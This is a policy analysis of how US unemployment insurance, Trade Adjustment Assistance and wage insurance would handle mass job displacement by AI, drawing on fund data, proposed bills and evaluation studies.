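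In the 2008 downturn, about three dozen states emptied their unemployment insurance funds and borrowed, and their combined federal debt peaked above $40 billion. Employers took about ten years to pay it off. At the end of 2013, more than four years after the recession ended, states still owed the federal government $20.7 billion, and eight of them owed private investors another $9.5 billion. Almost none of the debt remained by 2019. One federal account still owes another $2.5 billion from that period and should finish repaying it in fiscal 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*.

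Several states also cut the maximum length of benefits below 26 weeks to protect their funds, so their workers had less cover in the next downturn.

### The pandemic

In 2020 almost six times as many people started state benefits as in 2019. The figures below are for fiscal years, which end in September, and dollar amounts are in billions.

| Fiscal year | People starting state benefits (millions) | Regular state benefits | Federal weekly supplement | Other federal emergency benefits | State tax receipts |
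|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| 2020 | 29.7 | 125.3 | 275.5 | 66.0 | 36.9 |
| 2021 | 8.9 | 61.3 | 162.8 | 153.4 | 50.4 |
| 2022 | 4.3 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 59.3 |

US unemployment programmes paid out nearly $850 billion over fiscal 2020 and 2021, of which regular state benefits made up 22%. The largest part, $438 billion, was a flat supplement of $600 a week until the end of July 2020 and later $300 a week. The average state benefit in fiscal 2020 was $308 a week, so the $600 supplement roughly tripled what the average recipient got, and many low-paid workers received more than their old wages. Another $130 billion went mostly to people outside the regular system, such as the self-employed, and $90 billion paid for extra weeks of benefits.

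Very little of the federal money came through Extended Benefits, the programme with a permanent trigger. Its federal share was $1.1 billion in fiscal 2020, compared with $10.5 billion for Congress's temporary extension. Congress voted for the emergency programmes in March 2020, when layoffs were sudden and visible everywhere. AI displacement that built up over several years might never cause enough alarm in any one month to force a vote. Senator Bennet's office credits the 2020 programmes with keeping people housed and fed, but criticises them for doing nothing to prepare the system for the next recession (*Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary*, 2025).

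The states have borrowed $111.5 billion from the federal government since the start of 2020 to pay their own share, and the amount outstanding peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021. State tax receipts rose 61% between fiscal 2020 and 2022, but this overstates what employers paid because the totals for 2021 and 2022 include other money. Many states used federal relief funds to repay or avoid loans, so federal taxpayers covered part of a debt that employers would otherwise have repaid.

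Some states are taking years to repay the federal money they used for unemployment benefits. California owed $21.4 billion at the start of 2026, nearly all of the states' remaining unemployment insurance debt to the federal government. Massachusetts agreed in January 2025 to repay $2.03 billion of emergency federal money that it had overdrawn, and its unemployment fund still pays out more than it takes in, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Now is the Time* (2026).

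### What borrowing can spread

Governments can cover a shared loss partly because nobody can opt out. Workers who know their jobs are safer may refuse a private policy at the average price, but employers must pay the unemployment insurance tax regardless.

The power to tax also lets a government borrow after a disaster. A private insurer can't count on this, because its customers could leave when it raised premiums to repay the debt. It therefore has to hold capital beforehand. If the government borrowed the whole $240 billion of the illustrative scenario at 3.1%, the 2026 interest rate on loans to states, and repaid it over ten years, it would pay about $28 billion a year, or roughly $180 for each of the 155 million jobs that UI covers. If the 8 million lost jobs never came back, the annual cost per remaining job would rise only to about $190.

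Permanent job losses would be much harder to cover if benefits continued indefinitely. Paying 8 million people half their old wages would cost $240 billion a year, or about $1,630 for each remaining job. Borrowing can spread a one-time loss over many years, but a recurring cost needs a permanent tax. To raise $1,630 per worker, Wisconsin would have to charge over 11% on the first $14,000 of each worker's pay. Because states tax only the first part of each worker's pay, their revenue depends mostly on the number of jobs and doesn't grow with firms' profits. Each further wave of job losses would add claimants and shrink the tax base.

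UI limits its costs by ending benefits after a set number of weeks. In fiscal 2025, with unemployment at only 4.2%, 1.9 million people used up their regular benefits while 5.5 million started claiming, so roughly a third of claimants ran out. Extended Benefits, which add weeks when unemployment is above its recent average, also end in a long slump, because after two years of high unemployment the rate no longer exceeds that average. After the 2008 recession, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two to keep these benefits going. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, concludes that sweeping displacement would require other policies.

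### Who gets paid

Most unemployed people aren't receiving unemployment insurance at any given time. The insured unemployment rate of about 1.3% in fiscal 2026 implies roughly 2 million claimants, compared with 6.9 million people out of work. Some of the rest have used up their benefits, and others never qualified, such as new graduates, most people who quit and the self-employed. Many others qualify but don't claim benefits, and *Barriers to Benefits* (McQuillan and Moore, 2026) cites several studies estimating that only about half of eligible workers do.

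An experiment in Washington State tested why some people who seem eligible for unemployment insurance don't apply. It covered 50,000 people who had recently lost work, seemed likely to be eligible and had not applied. The state agency mailed some of them a letter explaining the programme and how to apply, and sent nothing to a control group. Two months later, the letters had raised the share applying by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 85%. The share approved rose by only 0.4 points, or 42%. Both effects lasted for the six months the data cover.

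McQuillan and Moore conclude that the letters worked mostly by making it easier to learn how to apply. Rejections rose among people who received the letter, whereas they should have fallen if the letters had mainly reassured eligible people who doubted they would qualify. Half the letters also stressed that workers earn their benefits by working. This wording added 0.4 points to applications, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.09). The effect was concentrated among higher-paid workers. That could matter if AI displaces programmers and analysts, who may not think of themselves as people who claim benefits.

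The people who got letters found stable work slightly faster, although more generous benefits usually lengthen job searches. McQuillan and Moore attribute this to Washington's rule that claimants must complete three job-search activities a week, which speeds up the search for those who comply and excludes those who can't or won't. In their model, the rule costs claimants about $200 a week, and easing it would benefit workers more than further outreach would. When an occupation has few openings, the rule would probably still exclude people without helping many find jobs. The Trump administration has proposed a federal rule requiring more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026).

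Some employers also deter workers from claiming benefits by challenging their applications, according to research cited by McQuillan and Moore. A tax that rises with claims gives employers a reason to do this.

### The scenario against today's funds

The Department of Labor projected that the state funds would hold $64.9 billion at the end of September 2026, after subtracting their loans. Tax receipts now slightly exceed ordinary benefits, so most of that money would be available for a new shock.

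The average weekly benefit is about $465, which is 40% of the weekly pay of a worker earning $60,000 a year. If all 8 million workers in the scenario drew it for 26 weeks, each would receive about $12,100, for a total of $97 billion. State unemployment funds would fall short by about $32 billion, much less than states borrowed in 2021. If only half claimed, the total would be $48 billion, and the funds could pay it without borrowing.

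The system looks solvent largely because it pays out so little. If the funds had to cover the scenario's full $240 billion, they would fall $175 billion short, more than three times the 2021 peak in state debt. The federal government could cover that shortfall, since it spent about $660 billion on emergency benefits in fiscal 2020 and 2021, but Congress would have to approve new spending.

These totals also combine states that differ widely and can't draw on each other's savings. If a fifth of the scenario's workers were in California, matching the state's share of the job cuts announced in 2026, their benefits would cost about $19 billion. California's fund held $20 million at the start of 2026, so the state would have to borrow nearly the full amount, which would almost double its debt.

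Officials can make employers in indebted states pay higher taxes, but they have been reluctant to do so quickly. The penalty tax on these employers should raise about $17 billion over the six years to 2031, less than California already owes. A further surcharge could raise California's federal unemployment tax rate to 5.9% for 2026, but the Department of Labor has historically waived it, according to Equifax's *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026*.

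### Longer benefits and union-run funds

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft bill that would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Weekly payments would replace at least 75% of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

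A worker who had earned $60,000 a year would get about $865 a week in an average state, or $45,000 over a full year. If all 8 million workers in the scenario claimed benefits for 52 weeks, the total would be $360 billion, half of it for the first 26 weeks. Unless Congress also paid for those weeks, the states would owe $180 billion and have $65 billion to pay it.

Unemployment would barely reach the 8.5% trigger, since it would peak at about 8.7% in this scenario even if nobody found work or gave up looking. If the trigger followed the national rate, it would stay off if a few hundred thousand unemployed people stopped looking for work, and everyone else would lose the second 26 weeks of benefits. Existing triggers work state by state, which would help where job losses are concentrated but not where they are spread thinly.

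The draft would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside regular UI, including gig workers. The Senate Finance Committee (2023) version paid $250 a week and covered new entrants to the labour force, so it could reach graduates who are never hired because AI does the work. Displaced workers who retrain could get up to 26 more weeks of support, but someone would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) lists eligibility among the difficulties of any AI-only scheme. Wyden's separate tax on data-centre operators would raise money for worker assistance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Unlike payroll tax revenue, revenue from this tax could grow as AI replaces workers.

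One objection is that generous benefits slow the return to work. McQuillan and Moore cite an average estimate that a 10% rise in benefits lengthens job searches by about 3.4%, so raising benefits from half to three-quarters of pay would lengthen searches by roughly 17%. The effect should matter less when jobs are scarce, since people are competing for the same few openings. In October, Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Democrats did not control the Senate.

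In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting workers choose between the state unemployment fund and a fund run by a union or another certified worker organisation, which would pay benefits, help with job searches and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would pay into these funds, the federal government would subsidise them, and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of each worker who switched. Union membership has fallen from about a third of US workers in the 1950s to about one in ten, and he wants the funds to reverse this by bringing unions into contact with people who have never belonged to one. He cites a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his essay. At least half of the voters polled supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

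Opponents could reasonably object to using a compulsory tax to help unions recruit. Letting workers choose their fund could also bring back adverse selection. If workers in safe jobs moved to union funds and took an average share of the money with them, the state would be left with riskier workers and too little money to pay their benefits. The transfers would therefore have to reflect each worker's risk. Sweden's system, in which unions play a large part, depends on heavy subsidies.

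Simultaneous job losses are a harder problem for a union fund, because its members often do similar work. A fund for call-centre staff could see most of its members claim in the same two years, while a state fund would still be collecting taxes on the wages of nurses and roofers. The union fund would need reinsurance from the federal government, or the same right to borrow that states have. Hertel-Fernandez says his plan should come with broader reforms to UI's finances, and without them the new funds would have the same weaknesses as the state funds.

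## Trade Adjustment Assistance

Unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers whatever the cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid more, and for longer, but only to workers whose job losses the US government had traced to foreign trade. Congress let the program lapse in 2022. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have pointed to it as a model for helping workers displaced by AI, often with little thought about how well it worked, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

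### From 1962 to 2022

President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and needed the unions' support, so the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 offered aid to workers who lost their jobs to imports. A worker could get up to 75% of her old wage for a year, counting unemployment benefits, and another 26 weeks of payments if she was in training. To qualify, she had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of her job loss. The government received 26 applications in the first six years and approved none until November 1969.

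Congress relaxed the eligibility test in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers as displaced by trade between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then judged petitions much more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in the next two years, and applications also dropped, perhaps because many workers thought the programme had closed. Congress later extended TAA to workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada, to suppliers of firms hit by imports, and in 2009 to service workers. The government certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980.

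In its last full version, TAA paid for training and gave workers a weekly allowance equal to their last unemployment benefit while they trained. Unemployment insurance and the allowance together could last 130 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). At today's average benefit of about $465 a week, that is roughly $60,000 over two and a half years, or one year's pay for a worker in the illustrative scenario. TAA also topped up the pay of some workers over 50 who took lower-paid jobs.

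Federal taxpayers paid for TAA's benefits, while employers' payroll taxes paid for the regular unemployment insurance that workers received first. Every eligible worker was entitled to the weekly allowances, but the law capped spending on training and related services at $450 million a year. Training typically cost about $7,500 per person per year, so the cap would have covered at most about 60,000 people a year.

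The 2015 law that renewed TAA also set dates for winding it down. Service workers lost eligibility in July 2021, and a year later the Labor Department had to stop certifying anyone. About 25,000 workers became eligible in fiscal 2022, 77% fewer than the year before, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

### How a group of workers qualified

Workers qualified as a group, usually everyone laid off from the same plant. Three or more of the workers, their employer, their union or a state agency could petition the Labor Department. Hyman (2018) calculates in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that companies filed 36% of petitions between 1974 and 2016, nearly as many as workers did.

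The department gave each petition to an investigator, who could subpoena confidential records from the employer. The investigator had to find that imports, or a move of production abroad, had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. From 2002, suppliers and customers of an affected firm could also qualify. An approved petition covered everyone the plant laid off from one year before it was filed until two years after it was approved.

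This spared workers from having to prove their cases individually, but it created a moral hazard for employers, because a firm had less reason to keep its remaining staff if it knew the government would support those it dismissed. Hyman therefore excluded workers dismissed after the decision from his study.

After certification, the state agency asked the employer for a list of workers and wrote to each of them. Under the 2002 rules, workers without a waiver then had to enrol in training within eight weeks of certification or sixteen weeks of losing their jobs, whichever came later. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) found in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* that about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit, and about half of those received training.

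If the scenario's 8 million workers took part at the same rates, 2 million would train. Their courses would cost about $15 billion a year, more than thirty times the cap, and allowances for the maximum period would add about $97 billion. The federal government spent far more on emergency unemployment benefits in 2020 and 2021, so it could afford this. Processing the petitions would be harder, because even at the 1980 pace of nearly 700,000 workers a year, certifying 8 million would take more than eleven years.

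### How few displaced workers it reached

Between 1974 and 2016, petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered 8.2 million workers, and investigators approved the petitions for about 63% of them. Many more workers never had a petition. Competition from China may have cost the United States as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

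*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) measured how public spending responded to Chinese imports in 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual government payments rose by $58 per resident. Disability insurance accounted for about $8 of the $58 and TAA for 23 cents.

The 23 cents is probably too low. Autor and colleagues knew only how much TAA money each state received, so they divided it among local areas in proportion to unemployment payments. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, used the addresses on the petitions instead and found a response 1.7 to 3.3 times as large. Even 3.3 times 23 cents is less than 80 cents out of $58.

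Kim and Pelc also looked at why some places got much more help than others after similar losses. Workers filed fewer petitions in districts whose members of Congress voted or spoke against TAA, and people there searched for it less on Google. Many eligible workers had never heard of the programme. UI has a similar problem, but a laid-off worker can claim it without anyone organising a group petition.

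Other workers could not have qualified even if they had known about TAA. Autor and colleagues found that, among people without a college education, Chinese imports reduced employment outside manufacturing by about as much as inside it. One likely reason is that factory closures also reduce demand for local shops, transport and construction. TAA excluded shop assistants who lost their jobs this way because imports had not replaced their work. AI could similarly lead a café to lay off staff if it loses its customers when a nearby insurer cuts its claims department.

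### Whether the training paid off

The Labor Department commissioned the best-known evaluation from Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. D'Amico and Schochet, who led it, matched TAA participants from 25 states with workers who claimed unemployment benefits but did not qualify for TAA. They matched people on characteristics such as age, education, previous pay and time in the job. Most of the participants had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The researchers could not assign workers to TAA at random because everyone eligible was entitled to it.

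In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned $3,300 less than the comparison group or about the same, depending on how the evaluators defined that group. Of those who had taken occupational training and were working by then, 37% had jobs in the field they had trained for. D'Amico and Schochet estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, counting lost earnings and the cost of the programme. Participants bore about half of this loss. They spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme and did not earn enough afterwards to make up for that time.

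The trainees were at a disadvantage because about half finished their courses after the 2008 recession had begun, while the comparison group had mostly looked for work earlier. Four years may also be too short to see the full return on long courses.

Hyman's study covers a longer period and has a better way of finding similar workers to compare. The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators largely according to their workload, and some investigators approved far more than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different answers by luck. Hyman linked the petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 workers and compared those who got lenient investigators with those who got strict ones.

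Hyman found that workers gave up about $10,000 of income while training, but earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from spending more time employed. The yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. He estimates the return on the programme's costs at between 0% and 9.1% a year.

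Hyman's result is more convincing than the other study's, which relied on matching and so cannot rule out hidden differences between people who join a programme and people who don't. But his result applies mainly to borderline cases, in which the choice of investigator made a difference. He also excluded people who had earned more than $50,000 a year, and his sample came mainly from stand-alone factories. His result is therefore little guide to what retraining would do for a programmer or an analyst.

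There are two other reasons to expect smaller gains for workers displaced by AI. First, Hyman thinks the benefits faded because the new skills became obsolete. Between 2001 and 2007, trainees most often aimed for jobs such as computer operator, office clerk and transcriber, and AI can now do much of that work. Second, in areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Moving from Ohio to Texas helps much less if the same occupations are shrinking in both states.

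### Proving that AI cost a worker her job

TAA investigators could measure imports, which pass through customs, and could check whether a factory had moved abroad. It would be harder to tell whether AI caused a layoff, because firms usually get AI through a software subscription, and most will have one whether or not they lay anyone off.

A firm may also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 60 of an insurer's 200 claims handlers leave over two years and the insurer replaces them with AI, there is no layoff to investigate. Similarly, Autor, Dorn and Hanson, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), found that manufacturing employment fell after Chinese imports rose because fewer people entered the industry, not because more existing workers moved elsewhere. TAA did not cover people whom factories never hired.

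Layoffs often have several causes. A company that hired too many people in 2021, now pays more to borrow and has just bought an AI system may dismiss 50 people for all three reasons. TAA did not require trade to be the only cause, but an investigator still had to judge how much trade mattered. Researchers such as Frank and colleagues have not settled how much AI contributes to job losses, even across whole occupations.

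A worker may also lose her job because of AI that another company uses. A translation agency may lose its customers because they now use AI themselves, or because a rival that uses it charges less. The agency's records would show only falling sales. To find the cause, an investigator would have to ask other firms what software they use and why they stopped buying, and those firms may not want to answer.

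Investigators depend on employers for evidence, so employers' motives matter. Employers lost little by blaming trade for layoffs, since taxpayers paid the benefits, and many companies filed the petitions themselves. Their petitions were approved at a rate about 22 percentage points higher than petitions from state agencies, according to Hyman. If an AI programme worked the same way, employers might be too willing to blame AI, since doing so would get their former staff better benefits and might please shareholders. If employers had to pay a tax for each job they cut because of AI, they would probably blame something else.

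### Attempts to count AI layoffs

New York was the first state to ask employers whether AI had caused a mass layoff. State law already required firms with 50 or more employees to give 90 days' notice of a layoff affecting a third of their workforce or at least 250 people at one site, according to Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student. The notice form now has a box to tick if AI or automation was a cause. Neither a company with 1,000 employees that dismisses 200 nor one that stops hiring has to file. The box also records only what the employer chooses to report, which is also the weakness of the Challenger count of job cuts.

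Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026). The bills mostly aim to collect better data and support training. One, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require employers to report layoffs caused by AI. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilot schemes, grants and tax credits could expand quickly enough if many people lost their jobs.

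Reports like these could still be useful as statistics, because errors matter less in a national trend than in a decision about one person's income. They would probably become less accurate if benefits or taxes depended on them, because employers would have more reason to distort their answers.

The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending TAA to automation in a way that would need less investigation. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would apply with information about their own layoffs. The list would speed up decisions but create basis risk. If it included bookkeepers but not warehouse planners, a bookkeeper laid off because her employer went bankrupt might qualify, while a planner replaced by an AI system might not.

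### Paying by cause or paying everyone

TAA bases aid on the cause of a job loss. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), it was meant to ease workers' transition, compensate them for an injury and reduce political pressure for protectionism. The argument for compensation is that a policy that makes the country richer should not leave a few people to bear the losses. That argument also applies to AI, and a tax on the firms that profit most from AI could pay for the benefits. Congress planned something similar in 1974, when it created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation.

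Some evidence supports the political argument. A study of the 2004 election, described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was stronger where the government had rejected more of the TAA applicants. D'Amico and Schochet noted that if TAA helped even modestly to pass free-trade laws, its benefits would exceed its costs. The same calculation works for AI only if faster adoption is good for the country, which many of its opponents dispute.

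Limiting help to workers who lost their jobs for a particular reason also keeps the cost down. About 5.5 million people started drawing state unemployment benefits in fiscal 2025, and TAA typically spent about $22,500 a year on someone in training, including the allowance. Offering the same help to all of them could cost over $120 billion a year even without mass displacement by AI, although many would find work before using much of it.

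The main argument for covering everyone is that sorting workers by why they lost their jobs takes time and leaves out people with the same needs. Many workers certified for TAA waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that officials put more effort into keeping the wrong people out than into getting the right people in. It adds that an AI-only scheme could give a well-paid analyst far more than a cleaner who lost her job for some other reason. President Nixon made a similar case in 1973 when he proposed phasing out TAA and paying higher unemployment benefits to everyone. Muhlhausen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2013), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticized TAA's benefits as too generous for the small share of laid-off workers who got them.

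The Washington Center for Equitable Growth favours better support for all displaced workers, with a smaller supplement for those whom AI harms in unusual ways. That approach seems better if displacement is large, because investigators would be unable to keep up with claims, most of which would be plausible. If AI displaced only a few hundred thousand people a year, a separate programme would be affordable and manageable, but its investigators would face the hardest cases, in which AI was one of several causes.

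Dunn suggests that states could avoid having to determine what caused a layoff by automatically enrolling workers who receive a mass-layoff notice in TAA-style benefits. That would be quick, but it would leave out workers dismissed in small groups.

### The bill to bring it back

The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to accept new petitions since July 2022, and it shut down its online filing system in May 2025, according to a department notice. Petitions kept arriving after July 2022, and by December 2024, 995 of them, covering about 150,000 workers, were waiting for investigations the department had no power to begin, according to its *Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

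Before TAA lapsed, the House voted to extend it in November 2021 and again in February 2022, each time as part of a much larger bill, but neither extension became law. Another bill followed in 2023. In March 2026, Representative Linda Sánchez introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to committee.

The Sánchez bill would make it easier to qualify. A single worker could petition. Trade would only have to contribute to a layoff, because the bill deletes the word "importantly" from the test. The bill would restore eligibility for service workers and extend it to agency staff and remote workers. Workers who finished their training while state or national unemployment was 5.5% or higher could get up to 26 more weeks of allowances.

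The eligibility rules still depend on trade. The petitioners' employer must have lost business to imports, moved work abroad, or been hurt by a fall in exports or in the imports it needs. Before TAA lapsed, Senator Gary Peters proposed extending it to workers who lose their jobs to automation, but the Sánchez bill's eligibility section does not include them. A call-centre worker in Ohio would qualify if her employer moved her job to Manila, but not if it gave the job to an AI system.

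## Wage insurance

TAA included wage insurance, which paid older workers to go back to work instead of retraining. Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 loses her job and finds another at $40,000. If wage insurance covers half the gap, she gets $10,000 a year on top of her new pay, or $20,000 over two years.

Unemployment insurance stops when she starts work, which makes a low-paid job less attractive. The average benefit is worth about $24,000 at a yearly rate, so the $40,000 job raises her income by only $16,000. With wage insurance, it raises her income by $26,000.

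She also had a reason to find work quickly. Under TAA, the two-year payment period began when a worker started her new job or used up her regular unemployment benefits, usually after 26 weeks, whichever came first. She could collect the full $20,000 if she found the $40,000 job within six months, but if she took a year, she would have only 18 months of payments left, worth $15,000.

Wage insurance could steer people into poor jobs. Suppose the worker could take the $40,000 job now or keep looking and probably find one at $48,000. The better job would raise her income by $8,000 a year without wage insurance but by only $4,000 with it, because the two jobs would then bring in $50,000 and $54,000. She might take the worse job and still be in it when the payments stopped. A subsidy based on earnings could also reward people for working fewer hours, so a German scheme adjusted its payments for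 hours and a Canadian one covered only full-time work.

### The American programme

Congress created TAA's wage insurance as a pilot in 2002 and made it permanent in 2009. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started their new job, which could pay no more than $50,000 a year. They received up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000 (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). The worker in the example would have reached that limit after one year. A programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received payments, averaging about $5,600 each.

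Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. They linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau earnings records and compared workers laid off just after turning 50 with workers laid off just before. Both groups could get TAA's training and longer unemployment benefits, but only the older group could get wage insurance straight away. The researchers left out people who turned 50 soon after their layoff, because those people became eligible while still looking for work.

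Turning 50 also makes it easier to qualify for disability insurance, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, the researchers looked at 48,500 workers whose petitions the Labor Department had rejected. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after their layoffs, those just over 50 were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a job than those just under 50. Among 28,000 workers with approved petitions, those just over 50 were 8.8 points more likely to have a job. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance on employment two years after a layoff.

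Over the first two years after a layoff, eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect had disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned $18,260 (27%) more over those four years than workers who were just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630.

Most of the extra earnings came from returning to work sooner. Workers just under 50 took nearly 18 months on average to find a job, and eligible workers took about three months less. Eligible workers' new jobs were no worse on any measure that Hyman and colleagues checked, including starting pay, pay growth, and the size and age of the firm. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so returning early probably offset workers' willingness to accept lower pay. Eligible workers were no more likely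 to change industry, although early supporters had hoped wage insurance would also move people into growing industries.

The researchers also looked at age 55, when the disability rules ease again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment fell at that age among workers with approved petitions, as one would expect if wage insurance had caused the rise at 50. The size of the gain is less certain. The main estimate covers only layoffs where the researchers predicted that many workers would use wage insurance, and loosening or tightening that restriction gives gains of about $12,000 to $22,000.

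Almost half of the 16.5-point effect comes from the correction for disability insurance, so the estimate depends on how well the rejected workers represent the approved ones. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the team, compared workers aged 50 to 54 with those aged 45 to 49 and found small effects. The team now thinks this comparison hid the jump at 50, because older workers do worse after a layoff anyway.

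The effect is also large for a programme that paid so few people. About half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did received wage insurance, so at most about one eligible worker in eight received it. The offer may have led some others to search harder and find jobs that paid too much to qualify. Take-up was also probably higher at the firms in the main estimate. But the researchers' own model of job search predicts that wage insurance would shorten time out of work by only six or seven weeks, about half the measured effect. The measurement is too imprecise to rule out the smaller figure.

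### Whether it paid for itself

Wage insurance costs the government money, but it also saves money when people return to work sooner, draw fewer benefits and pay more tax. Hyman and colleagues estimated the savings at $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, slightly over half of which came from lower unemployment benefits.

They estimated the cost at about $3,100 per eligible worker by multiplying the average payment of $5,600 by 53%, the share of workers who had heard of the programme, and adding $149 for administration. Since far fewer than 53% received payments, the true cost was probably lower. On these figures, the programme saved the government roughly $7,700 per eligible worker. A rougher calculation from their published averages gives savings of $8,600 to $9,900, also well above the cost.

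The savings on benefits might not carry over to a scheme outside TAA. Because TAA's benefits could last up to 130 weeks, a worker who returned to work three months sooner usually saved the government three months of payments. Under ordinary unemployment insurance, a worker who finds a job after 15 months instead of 18 saves the state nothing, because her benefits ended long before then.

The extra tax would still roughly cover the cost. At the 19.3% income tax rate that the researchers assume, an extra $18,260 of earnings yields about $3,500 in tax, while their breakdown of the savings implies closer to $5,000. Wage insurance would then bring in slightly more than it cost, as long as it raised earnings as much as it did under TAA. Results from their model suggest it mostly would, because cutting unemployment benefits from 130 weeks to 26 reduces the effect of wage insurance on time out of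 work by less than 7%.

### Canada and Germany

Canada tested wage insurance in the mid-1990s in the Earnings Supplement Project. The project enrolled 8,144 displaced workers in five places and offered a supplement to half of them, chosen at random. The random choice makes the test more reliable than the American study in one respect. Workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks could receive 75% of the gap between their old and new pay, up to $250 a week, until two years after the offer (Voyer 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*).

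The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within those 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. But after 15 months, people with the offer were earning 4.6% less than the control group and had drawn almost the same amount in unemployment benefits. The supplement therefore cost the government a net $1,340 per person offered it. About two in ten of them received any money, and six in ten did not find a job in time to qualify.

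Hyman and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two countries to Canada's 26-week deadline for returning to work. More than 40% of eligible Americans who returned to work took longer than that and would have received nothing under the Canadian rules. The American pilot had the same deadline until 2009, and few people used the program.

A deadline explains why few Canadians received money, but not why earnings fell. The more generous rate may have contributed to that fall. When a scheme covers 75% of the gap between old and new pay, a worker who holds out for a $48,000 job instead of a $40,000 one gains only $2,000 a year while the payments last. In focus groups, workers said the offer led them to consider entry-level jobs, but didn't make them search harder or start earlier.

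Germany ran a scheme called Entgeltsicherung ("pay protection") from 2003 to 2011 for unemployed people aged 50 and over. It paid half of the gap in take-home pay in the first year and 30% in the second. People had to apply before they started the new job. Fewer than 10,000 had taken part by 2006. Participation rose to almost 20,000 in 2011 but remained small compared with other German programmes.

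*Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2016) describes an experiment on whether people failed to join the scheme because they didn't know about it. In October 2011, the researchers posted a brochure about the scheme to 2,600 randomly chosen eligible men. The brochure raised awareness by 20 percentage points and the share who joined by two or three points among men aged 50 to 59. Men aged 50 to 54 were no more likely to find work, so the extra payments in that group apparently went to people who would have found jobs anyway. Among men aged 55 to 59, the share who had found a job by the end of 2012 rose by about four points.

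We can learn little about a permanent scheme from the German test, because the programme closed to new applicants three months after the brochures went out. Most of the gain for men in their late fifties came after it closed, when a new job no longer brought a subsidy. Van den Berg and colleagues also found that most of their estimates of how knowing about the scheme affected employment were no longer statistically significant once they fully accounted for how they had chosen the sample.

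The three studies support wage insurance that gives workers a long time to search for a job and doesn't require them to apply before starting work. They are less clear about how much it would raise earnings. The American result is the most encouraging, but it depends on a complicated comparison and applies only to people around 50.

### When many people are searching

Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the American programme, so those who were eligible could find work faster without noticeably reducing the jobs left for others. If 8 million people lose their jobs within two years, those who search harder may only take jobs that others would have found. If 100 people were competing for 60 vacancies, for example, wage insurance could fill the vacancies sooner, but 40 people would still have no job.

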